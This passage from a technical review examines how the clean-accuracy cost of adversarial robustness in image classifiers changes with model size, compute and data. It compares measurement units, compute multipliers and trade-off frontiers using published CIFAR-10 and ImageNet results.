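Other studies have also found jumps that don't depend on the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models and tested them on multiple-choice exams. Accuracy stayed at chance until training loss fell to about 2.2, and then it rose. The probability the models gave the right answer, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition that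 differ only in their random starting point. Their results fall into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

A change of unit may or may not remove a trend, and researchers can check by recalculating the cost from the same accuracies. Wei's reply also applies to robustness, because a company that needs ten right answers in a row should measure the cost per batch of ten, even if the cost per image gives a smoother curve.

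### Is log-odds the natural scale?

If accuracy has a natural scale, log-odds is a good candidate. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on the usual test images and on new sets of natural photographs. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on log-odds axes, and on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set the standard models fell almost exactly on a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar lines for many other pairs of test sets, using more than 3,000 models and a closely related scale called the probit. The fit was better than on ordinary axes because, they explain, a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line there only over a limited range.

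Suppose that standard and robust models always differed by 0.81 in log-odds, as the small models in the example above do. When the standard model's accuracy was 60%, the robust model's clean accuracy would be 40%. At 90% it would be 80%, and at 99% it would be 97.8%. The gap would fall from 20 points to 10 and then to 1.2. A researcher who used log-odds would see no change, and might reasonably say that the gap in points fell only because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

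But no one has shown that the cost behaves this way. Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of one model on two sets of images, whereas measuring the cost means comparing two models on the same set. Even a straight line on log-odds axes implies a constant gap only if its slope is 1.

The straight lines may not mean much. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) finds that two joined line segments on ordinary axes fit the ImageNet results almost exactly as well as one line on probit axes, and suggests that the good probit fit could be a coincidence. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stays curved on probit axes when the data contain spurious correlations, such as a background that usually appears with a certain label. Log-odds is a convenient scale for accuracy, but these results give no reason to treat it as the true one.

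Adjusting for accuracy can also hide the loss a study is meant to measure. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on video frames, counting a frame as correct only if the model also classified the neighbouring frames correctly. On average, the models scored 6.7 points higher than expected for their clean accuracy, based on other models' results. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50. The adjustment made them look good because their clean accuracy was so low.

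### One unit or several?

Epidemiologists face the same choice when they ask whether health gaps between rich and poor are closing. *Measurement of social inequalities in health* gives an example. If a health programme's coverage rises from 40% to 60% among the rich and from 20% to 30% among the poor, the ratio stays at 2 while the gap grows from 20 points to 30. Meanwhile, the poor go from being 1.33 times as likely as the rich to lack coverage to 1.75 times as likely. Ratios of successes and ratios of failures can move differently, as the retained share and the error ratio do, so reporting the cost "in proportion" is ambiguous unless the author says what it is in proportion to.

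Such cases also occur in real data. *Persistent socioeconomic inequalities in cardiovascular risk factors in England over 1994-2008* reports that obesity among older women rose by about 57% in both the least and the most deprived areas. The rise was 10.2 points in the least deprived areas and 14.3 in the most deprived, where obesity was already more common, so the gap in points widened. *Changing relative and absolute socioeconomic health inequalities in Ontario, Canada* reports that early deaths among adults became less common between 1992 and 2017, while relative inequality between social groups rose by 33% for men and 30% for women. Absolute inequality showed no clear trend until 2006, then increased.

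Some epidemiologists favour a single measure of success. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education in Scotland* describes Mackenbach and colleagues' argument that a smaller absolute gap should count as success, because relative gaps are harder to reduce while everyone's health is improving. It objects that relative inequality in mortality has fallen in both Great Britain and the United States. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007), which Mackenbach co-authored, notes that there is no consensus on which measure is most meaningful.

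Others want researchers to report several measures. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on health care for mothers and children, argues that absolute and relative trends can go in opposite directions without contradiction, because they answer different questions. *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition* quotes Harper and Lynch's advice to use a "suite of indicators". Its own analysis of 59 countries measured the trend in 12 ways, all with very similar results.

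Someone deciding whether to deploy a robust model needs only one unit, and the choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. If every mistake does the same harm, the right unit is the point gap, and a fall from 10 points to 5 is a real improvement even if the error ratio hasn't changed. Adding the log-odds gap wouldn't help this person decide.

A single unit is much harder to justify when researchers claim in general that the accuracy cost of robustness shrinks as models grow. The claim could mean that the number of extra mistakes falls, or that robust models benefit more from scale than standard models do. The equal-factor example fits only the first meaning. Reporting several units exposes the difference, but lets researchers emphasise whichever result they prefer. Schaeffer and colleagues raise a similar concern about BIG-Bench, which has so many combinations of task, metric and model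 that some will show a sudden jump by chance.

A simple safeguard is to publish both clean accuracies at every size, with enough decimals to calculate error rates when accuracy is near 100%. Readers can then calculate the cost in any unit and use the error ratio and the retained share to check whether the four units agree. When they disagree, a claim that the cost shrinks or grows needs to name its unit.

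Researchers can also avoid the choice by matching, which Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend. To compare how fast two groups forget, for example, researchers can first give each group enough study time to reach the same score. For robustness, they can measure how much larger a robust model must be, or how much more training compute it needs, to equal a standard model's clean accuracy. Two models with equal accuracy are equal in points, proportions and log-odds, so the answer doesn't depend on the unit of accuracy.

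## What changes when models are matched by parameters, data or training compute?

Most comparisons of robust and standard models use the same network design for both, which matches them by parameters, but the robust model takes several times as much computation to train. If developers spent that extra computation on the standard model, by making it larger or training it on more images, its accuracy would probably rise, which would widen the measured accuracy gap between the two.

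### Why robust networks take more computation to train

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. An ordinary training iteration has a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the iteration takes about as much as three forward passes.

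For ten-step adversarial training with the TRADES loss, Bartoldson and colleagues count the equivalent of 27 forward passes. Each attack step needs a forward pass and a backward pass. This backward pass takes only about as much compute as a forward pass because it computes gradients for the image and not for the weights, so the ten steps count as 20 forward passes. The attack also needs the network's output on the clean image, which adds one. Computing the loss adds two, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image, and the backward pass through both adds four. The total is nine times the three for ordinary training.

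By the same count, training with K attack steps comes to 2K + 7 forward passes. One-step training therefore takes 3 times as much compute as ordinary training, seven-step training 7 times and ten-step training 9 times. These factors depend somewhat on the counting rule. Debenedetti and colleagues count every backward pass as two forward passes, which would put ten-step training at about 11 times the compute of ordinary training, even without the extra passes for TRADES.

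For a complete training run, Bartoldson and colleagues find that

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images the network processes. The usual formula for language models is 6 × N × D, with D in tokens, but adversarial training explains only a small part of the difference. Convolutional networks apply each weight at many positions in an image, so a forward pass through one of these networks takes about 290 operations per parameter. Multiplying 290 by 27 gives roughly 7,800. Ordinary training of the same network would take about 870 × N × D.

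### What each kind of matching leaves free

| Matched by | The same for both models | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Size, and so the cost of running the model | Training data and training compute |
| Data | Training images | Size, passes through the data, training compute |
| Training compute | Total FLOPs | The split between size, images and attack steps |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary images | Training compute, which becomes the measured cost |

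Matching by parameters suits a company that will use a model heavily, because a robust network takes no more compute to run than a standard network of the same design. Matching by training compute suits a developer with a fixed amount of compute for training. With ten-step training, the robust network's N × D must be one-ninth of the standard network's. The robust network could be the same size and process a ninth as many images, or it could be a third of the size and process a third as many images.

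As a hypothetical example, suppose a robust network has a clean error of 12% and a standard network of the same size, trained on the same data, has 6%. The accuracy cost is then 6 points. Suppose the robust network's clean error also falls with training compute to the power −0.15. If its compute must be cut to a ninth to match the standard network's, its error is multiplied by 9^0.15, or 1.39, and rises to 16.7%. The accuracy cost at equal compute is therefore 10.7 points.

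If adversarial training takes nine times as much compute as standard training at every size, this adjustment multiplies every error ratio by 1.39. The accuracy loss is larger at equal compute, but the error ratio follows the same trend with size. The trend changes when the training overhead varies with size. If researchers save compute by using ten attack steps for their smallest network and two for their largest, the overhead falls from 9 to 3.7, and the adjustment multiplies the small network's error by 1.39 but the large network's by only 1.22. The error ratio then looks more favourable to large networks at equal compute than at equal parameters.

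Matching models by data is ambiguous, because the amount of data can mean the number of different images or the number of images processed, counting repeats. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated the two by training on 1/k of the CIFAR-10 training set for k times as many passes, which kept compute constant. Their networks limit how much the output can change when the input changes, so they could calculate a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy, called certified robust accuracy, without running an attack. They used a small perturbation budget, an ℓ2 change of at most 36/255 (about 0.14). Each doubling of the number of different images raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points. Extra passes through the same images helped much less, and their benefit faded as compute increased.

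The networks in these experiments had enough parameters to learn to classify the training images robustly, but this robustness did not carry over well to new images.

Prach and Lampert also explain why a dataset that is large enough for standard training may be too small for robust training. They construct an artificial problem in which each input has one tiny feature that always reveals the label, and large features that determine the label only through an arbitrary lookup table. A standard model can classify every input correctly using the tiny feature. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust model has to learn the table, which has at least 64 entries for every training example. On average over all such tables, no learning method reaches 51% robust accuracy. A larger network wouldn't help, because the training data don't contain most of the table's entries.

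CIFAR-10 partly resembles this problem, though it is much less extreme. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. A standard network trained on what remained still reached about 85% accuracy, although these features are too faint for a robust model to rely on. If networks grow while the training set stays the same, the robust model may therefore run short of data before the standard model does, and the accuracy gap between them could stop shrinking or start to widen.

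### Robust accuracy at each compute budget

Debenedetti and colleagues tried to measure how far compute alone can take adversarial training. Their 320 CIFAR-10 models include four sizes of WideResNet, and they also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the number of passes through the data and whether training included a million generated images. They divided the range of training compute, which spans about two orders of magnitude, into 19 bins and kept the model with the highest robust accuracy in each. A curve through these best models gave

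robust accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

with accuracy in percent. By this formula, ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. A model with 60% robust accuracy, close to the 60.14% of their best model, would reach about 61.4%. Since they give the exponent to only two decimal places, the true prediction could be anywhere from 60.7% to 62.1%, but the gain is small in any case.

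From this they conclude that scaling compute helps adversarial training much less than standard training. But they didn't fit a curve for standard training, and comparing exponents of accuracy would have been misleading because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If tenfold compute raised a standard model's accuracy from 95% to 96%, its exponent would be log₁₀(96/95), or 0.0045. That is less than half the exponent for robust accuracy, so adversarial training would seem to benefit more from compute.

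Comparing the errors suggests the opposite. The standard model's error falls by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, while the robust model's error under attack falls by only 3.5%, from 40% to 38.6%. Exponents fitted to the errors would be about 0.097 and 0.015. Debenedetti and colleagues may well be right that standard training gains more, but a small exponent for accuracy isn't evidence of that, because it would be small for any model that is already accurate.

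Their compute axis also combines network size, training length and attack strength. A forward pass through the largest network takes 7.4 times as much computation as one through the smallest. Training for 400 passes through the data instead of 100 multiplies the compute by another four, and using ten attack steps instead of one increases it several-fold again. So a model far along the axis may have trained for longer or against a stronger attack rather than being larger.

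The training recipe mattered more than the predicted effect of compute. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published WideResNet-70-16, they got 59.92% robust accuracy instead of the reported 63.58%, and they could not find the reason. On their curve, closing that gap with compute alone would take several hundred times as much.

The curve is also of little use for estimating how much clean accuracy a model loses at a required robustness r, because Debenedetti and colleagues chose the best model in each bin by its accuracy under attack and fitted no corresponding curve for clean accuracy. Their result suggests only how much compute it takes to reach that robustness.

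### How to divide a training budget

Bartoldson and colleagues, who varied size and data separately, took the losses of eight sizes of WideResNet trained on five amounts of images from a single image generator. They fitted them with a formula that researchers had developed for language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more data would remove. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

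They then added image quality to the formula, using runs on three further sets of generated images. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The extended formula multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16, so poorer images raise the loss that no amount of data can remove. It also multiplies B by (1 + FID)^−0.28, so poorer images reduce the benefit of adding more images.

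Two models trained on the same number of images aren't matched by data if one set of images is worse. For a network with 53 million parameters and 30 million images, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.80 with the best generator, which has an FID of 1.65, and 0.92 with one whose FID is 14.26. Going from 30 million to 100 million images from the best generator would lower the loss by only about 0.03.

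For a fixed budget, the product N × D is fixed, and minimising L gives the best split:

best N ∝ FLOPs^(β/(α+β)), best D ∝ FLOPs^(α/(α+β))

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the best number of training images as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about 3 times larger and trained on about 3.3 times as many images. According to the fitted formula, this removes about 24% of the loss above the floor E, compared with about 21% if the whole tenfold increase goes into the network alone or the data alone.

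Networks of quite different sizes can use the same amount of training compute almost equally well. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the size of the best one could reach the same loss with only about 10% more training compute. Parameter count alone therefore gives little indication of how much training a network has had.

They tested the predicted split of compute between model size and data at the training budget of an earlier record holder, the 267-million-parameter WideResNet-70-16 from Zekai Wang and colleagues. All their fits implied that this network was too large for its budget. They replaced it with a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters and could process about 3.4 times as many images for the same compute. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, up from 70.69%. Someone comparing only these two networks by parameter count might conclude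 that larger networks are less robust.

The test is also fairly demanding because the 79-million-parameter network belongs to a group that Bartoldson and colleagues excluded when they fitted the formula. They left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest ones did worse than the formula predicted.

But the smaller network did no better on ordinary images, with a clean accuracy of 93.11% compared with 93.25% for the larger one. The difference is 14 of the 10,000 test images and could easily be chance. The more efficient split improved robustness at equal compute but left the accuracy cost about the same.

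That is compatible with the formula, because L combines clean and adversarial performance. It is the TRADES loss with β = 5, where β is the robustness weight, not the exponent above. L could fall by 0.05 because the clean loss fell by 0.05, or because the difference between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images fell by 0.01. Bartoldson and colleagues convert L into accuracy under attack, which is how they get their predicted ceiling near 90%.

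The fitted formula therefore can't be used to calculate the accuracy cost, because it doesn't predict the robust model's clean accuracy at a fixed robustness and there is no matching formula for standard networks. The budget split that is best for L may also differ from the one that gives the highest clean accuracy at a required robustness.

### The compute multiplier

With curves for both standard and robust training, researchers could match models by clean accuracy and calculate a compute multiplier. This is how many times as much training compute a robust model needs to equal a standard model's clean accuracy.

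Let C now stand for training compute, and suppose that a standard model's error is A × C^(−a), while a robust model's clean error is B × C^(−b). A, B, a and b are new constants here, and every model on the robust curve has the same robust accuracy r. To find the multiplier for a robust model trained with compute C, look for the smaller amount C′ with which a standard model reaches the same clean error:

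A × C′^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

C′ = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

compute multiplier = C/C′ = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

If b is smaller than a, the robust model's clean error falls more slowly than the standard model's, so the multiplier grows with compute. If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is constant, and if b is larger, it shrinks.

In the following invented case, the standard model's error is 10% × C^(−0.2) and the robust model's is 20% × C^(−0.15), with C in arbitrary units:

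| Training compute | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, error | 10.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Robust model, clean error | 20.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean-accuracy cost | 10.0 points | 6.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Error ratio | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Compute multiplier | 32 | 101 | 320 |

The accuracy cost falls by about two-thirds while the compute multiplier rises tenfold. At the largest scale, a company using the models would see fewer extra mistakes from robustness, but a developer who has to match a particular clean accuracy would need a larger multiple of the standard model's compute. With 10,000 units of compute, the robust model is only as accurate on ordinary images as a standard model trained with 31 units.

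The multiplier still isn't neutral between points, proportions and log-odds. When both errors follow power laws like these, it equals the error ratio raised to the power 1/a, so it always moves in the same direction as the error ratio. That is why it disagrees with the point gap in the example.

The multiplier also magnifies small differences in the error ratio. Here 1/a is 5, so if the first error ratio were 2.1 instead of 2, the multiplier would be 41 instead of 32. If a were 0.1, an error ratio of 2 would give a multiplier of 1,024. A huge multiplier can mean just that standard training gains little from additional compute, so a modest loss of accuracy corresponds to a large cut in compute.

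Researchers need to say whether they are starting from the robust model's compute or the standard model's, because the same two curves give a different ratio in each case. A robust model trained with 1 unit of compute uses 32 times as much as the standard model it matches. But to match a standard model trained with 1 unit, a robust model would need about 102 units (2^(1/0.15)).

Part of the multiplier comes from running the attack during training. If ten-step adversarial training caused no loss of clean accuracy at equal size and data, and ordinary training used its compute equally well, the multiplier would still be about 9. With a multiplier of 32, the robust model needs about 3.6 times the product of model size and data, and about 9 times as much compute per unit of that product. Generating attacks with less compute could therefore lower the multiplier without making robust models more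 accurate.

Measuring the multiplier requires standard models much smaller than the robust ones, and published studies often lack them. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, the robust Wide ResNet-50-2 has 68.4% clean accuracy. The standard ResNet-18 has 69.8%, although it is several times smaller and is the smallest of the three networks compared earlier. The multiplier must therefore be large, but how it changes with model size is unknown, because none of the three standard networks has accuracy low enough to match the smaller robust ones.

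### Safety costs reported as extra compute

Recent work on language models has begun to report the compute penalty of safety methods. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. During training, they steer what the model learns about a chosen subject into a small set of weights, which they set to zero afterwards. They tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as a harmless stand-in.

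The model's loss on other subjects was slightly higher than an ordinary model's. The paper converts this difference into compute by calculating how much an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. The penalty is about 5% (the introduction gives 6%), which corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.05. It was calculated for only one model size, so it can't show a trend with scale.

The penalty can also be negative. When Shilov and colleagues left out the biology articles and kept total compute the same, loss on subjects such as history and geography was lower than with ordinary training, because all the compute went to the remaining articles. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* recommends converting the capability lost at a fixed safety target into training compute, and allowing for negative values. A power law fitted to the penalty itself would fail in such cases, because negative numbers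 have no real logarithm. The compute multiplier avoids this problem because it stays positive, falling below 1 when a safety method helps.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the same conversion for language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trained on text from which medical content had been filtered. They compared each model's loss on medical articles with that of models trained on unfiltered text. Removing individual medical tokens made the largest model as weak on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent reduction in compute was about 30 times.

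These factors grew with model size. Rathi and Radford explain that loss on medical text falls with a smaller exponent after filtering, which is the case where b is smaller than a. But here the slowdown is the purpose of the method. They saw no noticeable drop in performance on multiple-choice questions about other subjects.

The factor of 7,000 is also uncertain because it appears to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve well beyond the data. The trained models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so a model with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would be far below the smallest. Any large multiplier has this problem unless researchers train enough small standard models.

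*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proposes converting lost capability into compute but doesn't do it. Its experiment on Pythia spam classifiers, described earlier, measures only the compute spent on the defence. That compute grew with model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest classifier has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so by this fit it needed about 33 times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute grew about 340-fold, because every Pythia model was pretrained on the same amount of text. Although larger models needed more defence compute, it fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%.

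The exponent may be too low because the adversarial-training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the training attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models, which probably raised their measured accuracy cost. The four smallest models all used the same recipe, but the interval for their exponent, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the recipe change lowered the overall estimate.

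These shares are tiny compared with the ninefold overhead for image classifiers because they were measured on classifiers built from models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. But they leave out any accuracy loss within the permitted 2 points. If a standard model's error falls with compute to the power −0.2, as in the invented case, a defence that raises clean error from 5% to 5.5% has a compute multiplier of 1.1^5, or 1.61. That half-point loss would be equivalent to 61% more training compute, about 200 times the largest share measured for the defence.

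## How can whole trade-off curves be compared across model sizes?

The compute multiplier and the clean-accuracy cost both describe a robust model at one level of robustness. A network's trade-off frontier is the curve formed by the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy it can reach, where raising one lowers the other. Comparing model sizes across levels of robustness means comparing these curves, which can differ in several ways at once.

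### Tracing a frontier

Finding the exact frontier would mean checking every possible setting of a network's parameters. Researchers instead train the network several times with different robustness weights and join up the results. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, described this formally. They write α(θ) for the average loss on clean inputs of a model with parameters θ, and β(θ) for its average loss under attack. Training then minimises

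ξ × β(θ) + (1 − ξ) × α(θ)

for several values of ξ between 0 and 1. Any model that achieves the minimum lies on the frontier of the two losses, because a model that improved one loss without worsening the other would have a smaller sum. Deng and colleagues used five values, from 0.001 to 0.999. They avoided 0 and 1 because training that ignores attacks completely might produce a needlessly fragile model when an equally accurate but sturdier one exists.

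Training a small and a large network with the same weight ξ on the loss under attack doesn't give them the same robustness. At the minimum, a slight further reduction in the loss under attack raises the clean loss by ξ/(1 − ξ) times as much. With ξ = 0.75, for example, the clean loss rises three times as much as the loss under attack falls, whatever the size of the network. The weight sets this ratio but doesn't determine either network's clean or robust accuracy.

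Comparing one result per model size can mislead when robustness also differs between the models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists three robust ImageNet XCiT networks, tested on 1,000 images. From the smallest (26 million parameters) to the largest (104 million), clean accuracy rises from 74.5% to 75.8% and robust accuracy from 43.1% to 49.6%. If standard XCiT networks gained more than 1.3 points of clean accuracy over the same range, the accuracy lost to robustness would appear to grow with size. But the largest network's robust accuracy is 6.5 points higher than the smallest's, and its developers could probably have exchanged some of that for clean accuracy. Three results aren't enough to calculate how much.

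### Three ways a frontier can improve

With R(s, r) again standing for the clean accuracy of a model of size s at robust accuracy r, a claim that the trade-off improves with size could mean any of the following:

- The frontier moves outward: R(s, r) rises with s at every r.
- The frontier gets shorter: the most robust model gives up less clean accuracy compared with the most accurate one.
- The exchange rate improves: developers give up fewer points of clean accuracy for one more point of robust accuracy.

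Only the exchange rate has a direct link to the cost. It is the slope of the frontier, −dR/dr. Since the standard model's accuracy S(s) doesn't depend on r, this is also the slope of the cost:

exchange rate = −dR/dr = dC/dr

The accuracy lost at robustness r is therefore the exchange rate added up along the frontier from the standard model to r. If larger models have a better exchange rate at every level of robustness, they lose less accuracy at every level. An outward shift of the frontier doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, because standard models also improve with size. A shorter frontier doesn't guarantee it either, because the frontier might stop at a lower robust accuracy.

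Deng and colleagues trained VGG networks, a plain convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 at several widths and depths. Wider and deeper networks had higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy, so the trade-off curve moved outward. But gaining clean accuracy also meant losing more robust accuracy in larger networks.

When a larger network loses more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains, gaining robustness may take less clean accuracy than in a smaller network. Suppose a small network loses 2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains, and a large one loses 3. To gain a point of robust accuracy, the small network gives up half a point of clean accuracy, and the large one gives up only a third of a point.

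The sacrifice could also be the total drop in robust accuracy from one end of the curve to the other. That drop can grow simply because larger networks reach a higher robust accuracy, which leaves more room for it to fall. Deng and colleagues published the curves as graphs without a table of values, which makes it hard to separate these explanations. They also found that the trade-off was more severe with larger budgets, and with ℓ∞ attacks than with ℓ2 attacks, so comparing curves for different attacks doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

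### Tuning the weight for each width

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, give the numbers for one such sweep. They trained WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss at three widths and six robustness weights, three times each, and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Width 10 has about 100 times as many parameters as width 1. The mean clean and robust accuracies, in percent, were:

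| Weight | Width 1, clean / robust | Width 5, clean / robust | Width 10, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.26 / 47.81 | 84.44 / 54.45 | 84.90 / 54.18 |
| 9 | 73.78 / 48.01 | 82.77 / 55.34 | 84.13 / 55.29 |
| 12 | 72.29 / 47.87 | 81.59 / 55.61 | 83.59 / 55.98 |
| 15 | 70.98 / 47.15 | 80.69 / 55.49 | 82.81 / 55.96 |
| 18 | 70.13 / 47.02 | 79.97 / 55.43 | 82.21 / 56.43 |
| 21 | 68.95 / 46.26 | 79.25 / 55.31 | 81.74 / 56.07 |

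The best TRADES weight increases with width, from 9 to 12 to 18, so comparing widths at one fixed weight can hide the benefit of extra width. At weight 6, the value from the original TRADES paper, robust accuracy falls from 54.45% to 54.18% between widths 5 and 10. With the best weight for each width, robust accuracy rises from 55.61% to 56.43%, and clean accuracy rises from 81.59% to 82.21%.

The drop at weight 6 is smaller than the variation between runs, which is 0.39 points at width 10. When Wu and colleagues used three other attacks, the wider network was instead 0.5 to 0.9 points more robust at the same weight. The benefit of tuning is clearer with the loss that Mądry and colleagues used. At the usual weight of 1, robust accuracy falls from 50.87% at width 5 to 50.12% at width 10, whereas with tuned weights it rises from 54.36% to 55.78%. The best weight for width 10 was the largest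 one tested, so an even larger weight may give higher robust accuracy.

Trying all six weights at width 10 took 192 GPU hours. To save time, Wu and colleagues tune the weight on a very narrow network, record the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness term at the end of training, and adjust the weight while training a wider network to keep that ratio. At width 10, this took 50 GPU hours, including the tuning, and gave 56.46% robust accuracy. The method is designed to maximize robust accuracy at each width, so it doesn't hold r fixed.

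### Why wider networks need a larger weight

Wu and colleagues trace the problem to perturbation stability, the share of test inputs on which an attack fails to change the model's prediction, right or wrong. A model counts as robust on an input only if its prediction is correct and stable. A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would be perfectly stable but right only 10% of the time. They argue that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy depends on both.

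With TRADES, stability fell as width increased at every regularization weight tested. At a weight of 6, it was 69.33% at width 1, 68.27% at width 5 and 67.25% at width 10.

Part of this decline is harmless. The share of images on which the network is stable but wrong (stability minus robust accuracy) falls from 21.52% at width 1 to 13.07% at width 10. Over the same range, the share on which it is stable and right rises by 6.37 points. Overall stability therefore fell between these widths only because the wider network is stable but wrong on fewer images.

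Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack. At weight 6, this share rises from 0.627 at width 1 to 0.638 at width 10, but the gap between clean and robust accuracy also widens, from 28.5 to 30.7 points. The same four accuracies therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether they are compared as a ratio or a difference. Neither measure is the accuracy cost of robustness. Between widths 5 and 10, the share falls from 0.645 to 0.638, so the width-10 network is slightly less stable than the width-5 network on the images it classifies correctly.

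Wu and colleagues base their explanation on the Lipschitz constant L, the most the loss can change per unit of change in the input. An attack with budget ε can therefore raise the loss by at most ε × L. They prove that L is at most of order √(m × H) for a fully connected network of width m and depth H, under certain conditions, including that the weights stay close to their random starting values. Making the network ten times wider raises this limit by a factor of √10, about 3.2.

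A higher upper limit allows wider networks to have steeper losses but doesn't prove that they do. Measurements during training are better evidence, because the largest gradients that the attack encountered were generally larger in wider networks. A larger robustness weight counteracts this by penalising unstable predictions more heavily.

### Exchange rates and where they start

The results at weight 6 and at each width's best weight give an exchange rate:

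| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Clean accuracy lost | 2.48 points | 2.85 points | 2.69 points |
| Robust accuracy gained | 0.20 points | 1.16 points | 2.25 points |
| Clean points per robust point | 12.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained seems to fall tenfold from width 1 to width 10, but much of this drop comes from starting the calculation at weight 6. At that weight, the narrowest network is within 0.2 points of its highest robust accuracy, where the curve is almost flat and further gains require giving up much more clean accuracy. The widest network is still 2.25 points below its highest.

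Exchange rates vary just as much along a single curve. For width 10, the rate is 0.7 from weight 6 to 9 and 3.1 from weight 12 to 18. In the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues' small ResNet-18 lost only about 0.2 clean points per robust point between weights 0.1 and 1. A small network can therefore have a better exchange rate than a large one if its rate is measured at low enough weights.

Noise also makes the rate unreliable, especially when the gain in robust accuracy is small. Width 1 gained 0.2 points, which gives a rate of 12.4. A gain of 0.1 points would have given a rate of about 25, and a gain of 0.3 points a rate of about 8. A difference of 0.1 points is within the variation between runs, so 12.4 is too precise for these data, although width 1 clearly had little left to gain.

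Exchange rates are easier to compare when they cover the same range of robust accuracy. The ranges for widths 1 and 10 don't overlap in this experiment, because robust accuracy is at most 48.01% at width 1 and at least 54.18% at width 10.

### Comparing at the same robust accuracy

The ranges of robust accuracy measured for widths 5 and 10 overlap. At 54.45% robust accuracy, width 5 has 84.4% clean accuracy and width 10 has about 84.7%, estimated by linear interpolation between the measured results. At 55.61%, their clean accuracies are 81.6% and 83.9%. The wider network's advantage grows from about 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points as the required robust accuracy rises.

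Whether the accuracy cost shrinks depends on how much a standard network gains from the same extra width, which Wu and colleagues didn't measure. If the standard network gained 1 point, the cost would grow with width at 54.45% robust accuracy and shrink at 55.61%. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same pair of frontiers, though variation between runs makes the smaller difference uncertain.

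A recent experiment includes the standard networks needed to check this. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They varied the perturbation budget used in training from 0 (a standard model) to 8/255, rather than varying the robustness weight, and tested every network against PGD at up to 8/255.

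Their results allow two comparisons. One uses networks trained with the same budget, 8/255. The other holds robust accuracy at the level that ResNet-18 reached with that training, using a straight line between the larger network's results at 4/255 and 8/255. The accuracy costs are:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10, same training budget | WideResNet-28-10, same robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
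| CIFAR-10 | 11.0 points | 9.0 points | 7.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.8 points | 18.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.9 points | 10.0 points | 7.8 points |

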